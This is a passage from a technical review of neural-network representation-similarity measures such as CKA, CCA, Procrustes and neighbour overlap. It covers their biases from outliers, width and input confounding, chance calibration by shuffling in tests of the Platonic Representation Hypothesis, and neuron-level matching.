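| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

They also produced heat maps resembling a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, from networks with accuracies of 85.3 to 85.7 per cent. When they plotted the last hidden layer of a network trained to make all layers similar, part of one class lay far from everything else. Training had produced the shift that the theorem describes, although no term in the loss specified it.

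Other evidence besides equal accuracy suggests that behaviour stayed the same. The loss penalised differences from the original outputs, and average accuracy on corrupted images stayed between 65.5 and 66.0 per cent, against 66.0 for the original. However, the vision transformer lost 3.5 points of accuracy when all its layers had to differ.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar outcome in language models trained to have a low CKA with another model. The score fell, but the models' outputs stayed very similar. The gradients of the prediction loss also kept a high CKA, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models met the objective without the intended change. The similar outputs are stronger evidence, because the gradient comparison relies on CKA, whose reliability is in question.

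### Blocks in the heat maps of large networks

These experiments changed the score deliberately, but ordinary training can also change it. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), by Thao Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith, reported that the heat maps of very wide or deep image classifiers contain large bright squares, in which many consecutive layers have almost the same representation. This *block structure* appears when a network is large relative to its training set. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier interpreted such similarity as a sign that a network had more layers than it could use, so the blocks suggested that some layers were redundant.

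Within a block, the first principal component explained most of the variance and was nearly the same in every layer, which suggested that it captured something important about the images. But blocks from networks trained from different seeds didn't resemble each other.

The same three researchers found the explanation two years later in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022). They measured how far each test image extends along the first component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one network these dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and in another, trained from a different seed, they had white ones. A plain blue image produced even larger activations in the first network than the photographs did, while a plain white image had little effect. The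 second network showed the reverse.

Leaving the most dominant 10 per cent of images out of the comparison removed the blocks in all three networks examined, without any change to the networks. In one network, leaving out 1 per cent was enough. CKA with Gaussian and cosine kernels was also sensitive to the dominant images, though the blocks were strongest with the linear kernel.

A bright block therefore means that a run of layers passes on the same large component, but it doesn't show that those layers do nothing to the other images. Low similarity between seeds is equally ambiguous, since two networks may differ mainly in which background colour produces large activations. The probe results for Kornblith and colleagues' overly deep network don't have this ambiguity.

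The blocks are more than an artefact, because background colour is a real property of the images and a tenth of a dataset is too much to dismiss as outliers. But a network can apparently be accurate without them. Nguyen and colleagues penalised any first component that explained more than 20 per cent of a layer's variance. This eliminated the blocks without reducing accuracy, and slightly improved it on CIFAR-100. Davari and colleagues trained networks two, four and five times the standard width to copy the heat map of a standard one. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy went from 93.9 to 93.3 per cent at twice the width, from 93.7 to 94.1 at four times, and from 93.7 to 93.2 at five times.

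### Massive activations in language models

Large language models also have dominant inputs. The rows of their tables are usually tokens, and a few tokens produce *massive activations*, values thousands of times larger than usual in a handful of columns. The main one is the token that marks the start of a text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that this token's vector grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of six models. The growth always starts at the same layer in a given model.

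They prove that this forces the table towards a single dimension. Let M be the squared length of the marker's row and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Projecting every row onto the marker's direction gives

σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other rows align with that direction. When M far exceeds R, one direction holds nearly everything. In Llama 3 8B, blocking the one step that enlarges the marker kept the entropy of the singular values, a measure of how widely the variance is spread, at 0.4 to 0.5 bits. Normally it falls to 0.02.

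Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not study CKA, but the effect on CKA follows from the earlier calculation. In texts of 512 tokens with one marker each, the marker starts to dominate at about 23 times the typical length, or less if D is large. Centring doesn't prevent this, because only a few rows carry the large values. Two layers that both enlarge the marker will then score close to 1 however they represent the words. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the token's hidden state stays highly consistent from layer to layer, even for very different texts, which would produce a block in a heat map.

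In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared a student language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with its larger teacher, Qwen3-4B. The middle layers had a CKA of 0.99, although the models scored 24.5 and 82.9 per cent on a mathematics test. In each model, the largest average activation of any column was about 50 times that of the median column. Yang and colleagues removed the largest 1 per cent of columns, 20 in the student and 25 in the teacher. The best-matching layers then moved closer to the same relative depth, but the final layers still matched only weakly, at 0.38.

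Other models are less extreme. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest column held about 9 per cent of the variance on average, with a range of 1 to 17 per cent across models. Even a 9 per cent share can affect CKA, because CKA squares the variances. If the other 91 per cent is spread evenly over 100 directions, the direction with 9 per cent accounts for about half of the sum of squares.

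### Inputs that already resemble one another

A high score can also come from the inputs, without any outlier. Let U be the matrix of raw pixels, with one row per image, and let a layer multiply it by a random weight matrix A. The Gram matrix of the result is UAAᵀUᵀ. If the layer is wide and its weights are independent with mean zero, AAᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity, so the Gram matrix is close to a multiple of UUᵀ. Any two such layers therefore have nearly the same Gram matrix up to scale and a CKA near 1, although neither has learned anything. Nonlinear steps weaken this effect gradually in deeper layers.

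Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding separate heavy noise to the weights of a trained image classifier. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the trained classifier and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of 0.95. Davari and colleagues similarly found high CKA between the early layers of a network trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, even though the filters looked quite different and linear probes showed that the features weren't equally useful.

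The correction that Cui and colleagues propose is a regression on the input similarities:

1. Compute the Gram matrix K of each layer, and the Gram matrix K₀ of the raw inputs.
2. Find the multiple of K₀ that best fits K, which is α = ⟨K₀, K⟩/‖K₀‖².
3. Subtract it, leaving K − αK₀.
4. Set any negative eigenvalues to zero and rescale, since CKA needs matrices that behave like inner products.
5. Compute CKA from the two corrected matrices.

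Rotation and overall scaling still do not change the score. In the example above, the correction lowers the random pair's score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher.

In a larger test, they compared a network trained on ImageNet with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks. The first figure in each cell is for random networks made by adding noise, and the second is for those made by shuffling weights.

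| Block of the network | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 3 | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 4 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 4% |

Beyond block 5, neither version detected more than 2 per cent. This may be correct, because the two datasets have different classes and may need different features in late layers. Alternatively, it may no longer be possible to subtract the influence of the inputs in deep layers.

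The correction had mixed success elsewhere. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on text in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and asked whether it changed more for languages less like English. With the correction, the rank correlation between the two kinds of similarity rose from −0.36 to 0.92. This is a large increase, but it rests on only four languages. The average correlation for predicting accuracy on corrupted images barely rose, from 0.139 to 0.145.

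Subtracting the input similarities also changes what the score measures. If two trained networks both preserve the similarities among their inputs because doing so helps with the task, the correction discards a real resemblance. The correction suits a study of what training has added, but is less suitable for predicting whether two layers will retrieve the same neighbours.

### No common threshold for a high score

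Even without outliers or confounding, it isn't obvious how high a CKA score has to be to count as good. To study this, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. During this process, they tested whether a linear decoder could read the task from the synthetic data, for example whether the monkey was attending to colour or to motion.

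For one dataset, the score at which the decoder recovered most of the information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on which of six measures was optimised. This score also varied between datasets. For Procrustes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a score above 0.5 was enough on one set of recordings, but another needed a score above 0.8. On that second set, data optimised for CKA never matched the recordings in the decoder test, even with CKA scores close to 1.

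The order in which the synthetic data acquired the principal components explains this. Optimising any of the measures reproduced the largest component first, but optimising CKA reproduced the smaller ones only very late. This is because CKA weights components by variance, which also made it slow to respond when components were deleted from BERT.

Optimised noise isn't representative of the models people compare with brains, so these results don't show how often a high score misleads in practice. But random data with the same variances as the recordings reproduced almost the same curves, so a researcher can use the variances alone to estimate which components a score of, say, 0.9 leaves untested.

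### How far the defence goes

Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to be sensitive to variance, and much of the criticism is compatible with that choice. Moving a class far from the others changes the geometry. This may not affect a linear classifier, but it could change the results of a search for similar images. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA, and that some of their transformations may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution with models whose training is unknown, and recommend using several measures and plotting the data.

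Such checks would expose many of the failures above. A first component that holds most of the variance is a warning sign, and a plot revealed the displaced class. Removing the outlier, input 3, also helps in the small example. It returns the CKA between X and its altered copy to 1 and lowers the score for X and Z from 0.99 to 0.66.

Procrustes, which Davari and colleagues recommend as a second measure, is vulnerable to the same outlier, so the choice needs more care than this advice suggests. When input 3 moves by 10, the Procrustes cosine between X and its copy falls from 1 to 0.62. When it moves in both X and Z, the cosine between them rises from 0.80 to 0.99. CCA is less affected, with a mean correlation of 0.93 between X and the copy, but it can't distinguish X from Z. Counting shared nearest neighbours limits the outlier's effect, since one input can affect only the lists in which it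 appears or should appear.

Deleting outlier columns before computing CKA means the score is no longer invariant to rotation, because a rotation would spread the outlier over all the columns. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deletes the five columns with the highest variance before comparing a language model's activations on clean and corrupted text, and treats CKA as one diagnostic among several. Deleting columns is reasonable when both tables come from one model. Deleting rows or a principal component instead keeps the score invariant to rotation.

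It isn't always clear which rows to delete. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that full stops and line breaks, as well as the first token, can trigger massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), running Gemma-3 models without the opening marker reduced the massive activations but didn't eliminate them, and worsened the predictions of all the Gemma models. It is safer to keep the marker in the text and drop its row from the table afterwards.

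The outliers may also matter to behaviour. Yang and colleagues trained students to match their teacher's hidden states as well as its predictions. Excluding the largest columns from the matching lowered the student's mathematics score from 55.6 to 45.3 per cent with one method and from 54.8 to 42.0 with another, but by only 0.4 points with their final method. A CKA score computed without those columns describes only the rest of the representation, so it can't replace the original score.

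Detecting the confounding that Cui and colleagues describe requires a comparison with untrained networks or a correction for the inputs. Inspecting spectra or removing outliers would not reveal it, because two random networks can have ordinary spectra. A spectrum can show which components barely affect the score, but only a probe or an intervention can show whether the network depends on them. The defence is therefore sound as advice for new studies, but it offers little help with a published heat map that comes without the activations, since a reader can't tell whether a bright square reflects the whole dataset or a few images with blue backgrounds.

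## Vision and language models: how much similarity is due to chance

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as image models and language models grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even though they learn from different data. One reason it gives is that pictures and text record the same underlying events. Another is that the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them.

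Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Row i of one table is a vision model's vector for an image, and row i of a second table is a language model's vector for its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text resembled the vision models more closely. The highest similarity score was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot.

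How much of the similarity is due to chance depends partly on what unrelated models would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that most common measures give unrelated models a score well above zero, and that this score rises as the models get wider and deeper. More capable language models are usually wider and deeper, so chance alone could produce a trend that looks like convergence.

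### Comparing who is near whom

Huh and colleagues' main measure is *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. Let N_X(i) be the set of the k inputs closest to input i in table X, not counting i itself. The score is the average share of neighbours that two tables have in common:

overlap(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

The score depends only on the order of the distances, so rotation, overall scaling and constant offsets don't change the score. In the running example, inputs 3 and 4 are each other's nearest neighbours in X and in its rotated copy Y, but inputs 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours in the distorted table Z. With k = 1, the overlap with X is therefore 1 for Y (if we break ties the same way) and 0 for Z.

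Huh and colleagues use k = 10. They first scale every vector to length 1, which would make X and Z identical. They also cap the largest activations, which limits the influence of outlying columns. Capping depends on the axes, though, so their version isn't strictly invariant to rotation.

They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but they made it after CKA had failed to show the trend clearly. When they restricted CKA to shared neighbours, the trend became clearer as they made the neighbourhood smaller.

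### What unrelated tables score

Suppose X and Y are n by p tables whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their linear CKA should ideally be zero, but it isn't:

1. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is n. There are p² entries, so ‖XᵀY‖² averages np².
2. XᵀX has p(p − 1) entries off the diagonal, each with an expected square of n. Its p diagonal entries are sums of n squares, each with an expected square of n² + 2n. Together they give ‖XᵀX‖² an average of np(n + p + 1).
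3. The ratio of these averages is p/(n + p + 1), which is a close approximation to the average CKA when the tables are large.
4. Centring removes one dimension from the columns. Replacing n with n − 1 gives p/(n + p).

The chance level is therefore 0.5 when the width equals the number of inputs. For tables of unequal widths p and q, the same steps give √(pq/((n + p)(n + q))).

The mean squared canonical correlation has a different chance level, about p/n. Whitening turns each table into p perpendicular unit vectors that span a random subspace. On average, a random unit vector has a fraction p/n of its squared length inside a p-dimensional subspace. Summing this over the p columns of Ŷ gives ‖X̂ᵀŶ‖² ≈ p²/n, and dividing by p gives p/n. This chance level reaches 1 at p = n, consistent with the theorem that CCA can't distinguish between layers wider than the dataset.

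For neighbour overlap, both neighbour sets are random choices of k from the other n − 1 inputs, so any neighbour in one table has a k/(n − 1) chance of being a neighbour in the other, whatever the width.

| Width, with 1,024 inputs | Linear CKA | Mean squared CCA | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
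| 4,096 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

In the comparison of vision and language models, widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number.

Real layers usually have a lower chance level than their width suggests, because a few directions hold much of the variance. If the rows are Gaussian with unequal variances, the chance level is D/(n + D), where D is the effective number of dimensions. A layer with 4,096 columns but a D of 50 has a chance level of about 0.05 instead of 0.80. One therefore has to estimate the chance level from the tables rather than from the layer's width.

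Width also inflates the score of tables that are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two Gaussian tables that share part of their signal. If c is the CKA with unlimited inputs, the expected score from n inputs at width p is about (p + cn)/(n + p). A true value of 0.25 becomes 0.625 when p = n, and the score approaches 1 as the width grows.

### Correcting for few inputs and few neurons

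The diagonals of the Gram matrices inflate CKA. A diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself, so it is always positive, while the other entries of unrelated tables are negative as often as positive. In step 1 above, the diagonals account for the whole expected value of np².

*Debiased CKA* removes this contribution. Let K and L be the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 be a column of ones. The estimate of HSIC, the measure of dependence in CKA's numerator, becomes

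[tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The second and third terms correct for centring. Using this estimate in both the numerator and denominator gives a score that averages about zero for unrelated tables and can be slightly negative. Le Song and colleagues derived the estimator, and Kornblith and colleagues recommended it in an updated version of their CKA paper.

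An unbiased estimator can still be inaccurate. In the running example, which has only four inputs, debiased CKA is 1 for X and Z as well as for X and Y, because the corrected matrices have so few off-diagonal entries that they coincide.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show how uncorrected CKA can mislead in brain research, where recordings often have far more columns than rows. They compared two image networks with brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures, and with magnetic recordings of brain activity for 1,854 pictures. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer, but it rose in the same way after they shuffled the brain responses so that none belonged to its picture, so the rise alone is not evidence about the visual system. For the magnetic recordings, shuffling did not change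 the score. Debiased CKA was slightly positive for the correctly matched scans, and about zero for the magnetic recordings and for shuffled data.

Recording only some of the neurons causes the opposite error. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA then underestimates the similarity of the full populations, by a factor of roughly

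1/√((1 + (D₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (D₂ − 1)/Q₂)),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two populations. If two perfectly matching populations each have 300 dimensions and a researcher records 200 neurons from each, the score is about 0.40 instead of 1.

The error comes from the denominator, which compares each population with itself and so pairs every recorded neuron with itself. Chun and colleagues remove those pairs, much as debiasing removes pairs of an input with itself. In simulations, their estimator recovered the true value even from small samples of neurons. Kang and colleagues found the same error in CCA.

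This second correction suits brains better than artificial networks, because one can usually record the whole layer of an artificial network. Gröger and colleagues tested both estimators on simulated tables with a shared signal and separate noise in every column. Debiased CKA agreed closely with their own correction, while Chun and colleagues' estimator stayed near its maximum. The estimators probably disagree because Chun and colleagues set out to describe a much larger population of neurons, in which the noise would average out.

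### The best of many layer pairs

Huh and colleagues compared every pair of layers and reported the highest score, because nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest score will be above average even if the models are unrelated. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

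Gröger and colleagues compared unrelated synthetic models of 2 to 128 layers and found that the highest CKA rose with the number of layers. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum didn't solve the problem, because at a 5 per cent threshold about 38 of 768 unrelated pairs would pass by chance, and the maximum is the highest score among them.

The size of this effect depends on how much the scores vary. For Gaussian tables with 1,024 rows and columns, the standard deviation of CKA is only about 0.001, so taking the maximum adds a few thousandths to a chance level of 0.5. It can add more in real models, because layers differ in their chance levels and the maximum tends to come from layers where the chance level is highest. Outlying inputs also make the scores vary more, since an outlier in one table is sometimes paired by chance with an outlier in the other.

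### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together with a permutation test:

1. Compute the statistic to be reported, such as the highest score over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's tables, using the same order for all its layers. Each caption now belongs to the wrong image.
3. Recompute every pair of layers and take the highest score again.
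4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. Gröger and colleagues use 200 to 500 shuffles.
5. Sort the shuffled results together with the original one, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold τ. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of 501 values.
6. Rescale the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and set it to zero if it is negative.

Shuffling changes only which rows are matched, so each table keeps its width, variances and outliers. Unrelated models therefore score above zero at most 5 per cent of the time with any measure, and a perfect score is still 1.

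The rescaling in step 6 also makes sense for related models. In the Gaussian example above, a true CKA of 0.25 gave a score of 0.625 at a chance level of 0.5. With the chance level as the threshold, rescaling gives (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25, the true value. The formula (p + cn)/(n + p) shows that rescaling recovers the true value at any width. The actual threshold is slightly above the average chance level, so calibrated scores are slightly low.

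The test assumes that if the models were unrelated, any row could equally well have been matched with any other. Groups of related inputs, such as several frames from one film, violate this assumption, so the shuffle must take the groups into account. Shuffling also can't isolate the similarity that even untrained networks get from their inputs or architecture, because it destroys that similarity too. Checking for it requires a comparison with untrained models. Usama and Chang found a higher CKA between untrained language models than between trained ones, and they attribute part of the apparent convergence to shared architecture.

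### What remains of the trend

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs), using the same 1,024 images and captions. For each measure, they computed the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
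| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend weakens considerably for CKA and Procrustes but barely changes for neighbour overlap. With 1,024 inputs, overlap has a chance level of about 0.01 at any width, so there was little to correct.

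Procrustes is slow to recompute after every shuffle, so Gröger and colleagues tested it only with the four DINOv2 vision models. They also tested the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA on centred tables, on the same 48 pairs, and its correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31. On these pairs, the trend weakened slightly less for Procrustes than for CKA.

Debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration. Removing the bias from each pair of layers doesn't correct for choosing the best pair, so a study that reports the maximum also needs the shuffles.

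All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance by both CKA and neighbour overlap, but the increase in similarity with capability largely disappeared. The disappearance is less clear for linear CKA, where the correlation is still a moderate 0.45. Gröger and colleagues note that similarity has no true scale to check against, and they report little evidence for global convergence, not evidence against it.

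They propose a weaker claim, the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that models converge on which inputs are near each other. They present it as a refinement of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, because models can share neighbours without sharing a geometry, but not the reverse. They found the same contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap in videos paired with text, although only the larger video models showed a clear rise in overlap.

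### Neighbours without distances

Gröger and colleagues also conclude that the models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. Their evidence is that CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel fell to about zero after calibration. This is a weak test, because such a kernel makes each input similar to almost nothing but itself. Both kernel matrices are then close to the identity matrix and contain hardly any information about distances.

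You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, test the point more directly. They object that overlap and CKA differ in two ways, because overlap is local and does not depend on the sizes of distances, while CKA is global and does. To separate these differences, they use the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the least total length. Their score is the share of links that two trees have in common. Like overlap, it does not depend on the lengths of the links, but like CKA it is global, because each tree spans the whole dataset.

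On the same 204 pairs, this score also rose with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends to global structure. The near-perfect correlation could also mean that the two scores measure much the same thing. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

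Their results on distances are more informative. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ),

where d_X and d_Y are the distances in the two tables after dividing each by a typical large distance, and τ (here a tolerance, not the threshold above) sets how closely they must agree. At τ = 0.1, a 10 per cent difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.39. The average score then fell to 39 per cent of its unweighted value for neighbours and to 35 per cent for tree links. At τ = 0.01 it fell to about 6 per cent for both.

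Some decline is inevitable because a stricter rule can only lower the score. But the rise with model capability also flattened, which doesn't follow from the stricter rule. So more capable models are more similar in which inputs they group together, but there is much less evidence that they are more similar in the distances between inputs.

### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

Neighbour overlap remains above chance after calibration, but *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions how local the similarity is. Among 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent, and the closest match to a picture of a car may be the only other vehicle. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

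They kept the 1,024 original images and captions as queries and searched for neighbours in larger collections. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. The overlap between two language models, or between two vision models, was still high in the larger collections, so adding candidates doesn't automatically cause such a drop. When k was always 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models hardly changed as the collection grew.

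A correction for chance can't settle this dispute. An overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for ten neighbours among 15 million items, but it also means that the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. The similarity is real but coarse. The trend with capability was coarse too. Among a million items, it disappeared when the comparison used the ten nearest neighbours and returned when it used the nearest 1 per cent.

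Koepke and colleagues also examined ImageNet photographs with long generated captions. CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of its level between vision models, whereas a rank correlation of all the distances reached only 51 to 58 per cent. Three principal components accounted for 80 per cent of the CKA weight. The rank correlation was 0.75 with only those three components and 0.55 with all of them. Models of the same kind agreed on the smaller components, so these weren't just noise.

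The ImageNet results can be reconciled with those of Gröger and colleagues, who found that the increase in similarity with capability survived in a local measure and faded in global ones. The ImageNet results concern how much similarity there is, not whether it increases with capability. Both findings can be true if vision and language models share broad categories, and more capable language models sort captions into them more reliably.

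### Do newer models still converge?

Koepke and colleagues extended the original comparison to 55 language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models scored higher without becoming more similar to vision models. The line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than their average similarity would have. The older models' trend partly continued when the researchers measured capability by how well the models predicted text or by a test of common sense.

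*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) offers a partial defence, attributing the problem to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of what the picture shows. Across 21 language models, the correlation between neighbour overlap and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. Calibration did not change the 0.66 correlation. Shortening the descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered it only to 0.59, so their content seems to matter more than their length. Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with overlap.

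The paper also reports that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language models had an overlap above 0.3. That is higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which was trained on matched pairs, but well below the roughly 0.5 overlap between two models of the same kind. These results address the doubt about newer models, but they use ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they don't address the objection that the agreement is coarse.

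Even a firm trend would need careful interpretation, because similarity between networks depends on their training data in ways that needn't track capability. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. For a simple linear network they derive the correlation between the two learned representations. With more training examples than input dimensions, it is

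ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)),

where S is the ratio of signal to noise and α is the number of examples per input dimension. At S = 1, the correlation is 0.5 for α = 2 but only 0.09 for α = 1.1. With fewer examples than dimensions a different formula applies, and at α = 0.5 it gives 0.17. Similarity is thus lowest near the point where the network can just fit its training data exactly. Nonlinear networks trained on real images behaved in much the same way, and the more similar networks weren't always the ones that generalised better.

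Other evidence doesn't rely on similarity scores. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a model's hidden state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately relates these directions in vision and language models. When the researchers rotated a word's direction from a text-only model into a model that reads both images and text, and added it to one region of an image, the second model named a different object in that region. Chance similarity between wide tables could hardly produce such a specific effect. But the second model had also learned from text, so this experiment doesn't show that vision alone would lead to the same directions.

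## Neurons with meaningful axes: when ignoring rotation hides a difference

Two layers can have a CKA of 1 even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other. This matters for the many studies of brains and networks that concern single neurons, though not for those concerned only with geometry. A neuron's *tuning* is its pattern of responses across inputs, which is one column of the representation matrix. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) asked whether separately trained networks arrive at similar tunings, or only at similar geometry with unrelated axes.

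In the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, many of the 64 filters detect edges. After a random rotation of the filters, hardly any still looked like edge detectors. CKA, CCA and Procrustes nevertheless treat the rotated layer as identical to the original.

### What a nonlinearity does to a rotation

The next layer can undo an invertible linear map applied to a layer's output, but it can't always undo one applied before a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately. The usual example of such a nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

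Reordering neurons before the ReLU does no harm, because it reorders the outputs in the same way and the next layer can reorder its weights to match. Multiplying one neuron's input by a positive number is also harmless, because its output scales by the same factor and the next layer can divide by it.

A rotation, by contrast, can make ReLU discard information it would otherwise keep. Suppose two neurons receive the input (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). If we first rotate the input clockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes (0, −1.41), and the output is (0, 0). An input of (0, 0) also gives (0, 0), with or without the rotation. The rotation therefore gives the two inputs the same output when they would otherwise have different ones, so no later layer can tell them apart.

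Rotating the outputs after the ReLU and adjusting the next layer's weights to match still preserves what the network computes. But a 45° clockwise rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), and a ReLU neuron can't produce a negative output. The axes of a ReLU layer are therefore not arbitrary within one network. Experiments are needed to determine whether two networks learn the same axes.

### Pairing up neurons

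Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet from different seeds and correlated each channel in one network with every channel in the same layer of another. In the first layer, 17 per cent of channels had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37, 63 and 92 per cent in the next three layers, then fell to 75 per cent in the fifth.

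A neuron without a close partner might still correspond to a small group of neurons. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, predictions using an average of 2.5 channels had an error of 0.39, against 0.37 without the penalty. If the networks had differed by an arbitrary rotation, so few channels would have predicted poorly. In the third to fifth layers, even the unpenalised predictions were poor, so the experiment doesn't show how those layers correspond.

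For layers of equal width, Khosla and Williams define the *one-to-one matching distance* as the smallest value of ‖X − YP‖ over all permutations P. This is the Procrustes problem with reorderings in place of rotations. Checking every permutation would take far too long, but one can rewrite the problem as

d² = min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where xᵢ and yⱼ are columns of X and Y, and P can be any table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1. This is a linear problem, so its minimum lies at a corner of the set of allowed tables. Those corners are exactly the permutations, and standard algorithms find the best one quickly.

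The second form also extends to layers of different widths p and q. Each neuron in X starts with mass 1/p, each neuron in Y must receive mass 1/q, and a plan P moves mass Pᵢⱼ from neuron i to neuron j. Finding the plan that minimises Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² is an *optimal transport* problem. The square root of the minimum is the *soft matching distance*, which satisfies the triangle inequality. To get a similarity score instead, one centres each column, scales it to length 1, and maximises Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ⟨xᵢ, yⱼ⟩ over all such plans. At equal widths, the maximum is the average correlation between matched neurons.

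Suppose X has two uncorrelated neurons, and Y has two copies of the first and one of the second. In soft matching, each neuron in X has a weight of ½ and each neuron in Y has a weight of ⅓. The second neuron in X can send a weight of only ⅓ to its copy in Y, so the remaining ⅙ goes to a copy of the first, and the score is 0.83. Like CKA, soft matching depends on how many copies of a feature each network has.

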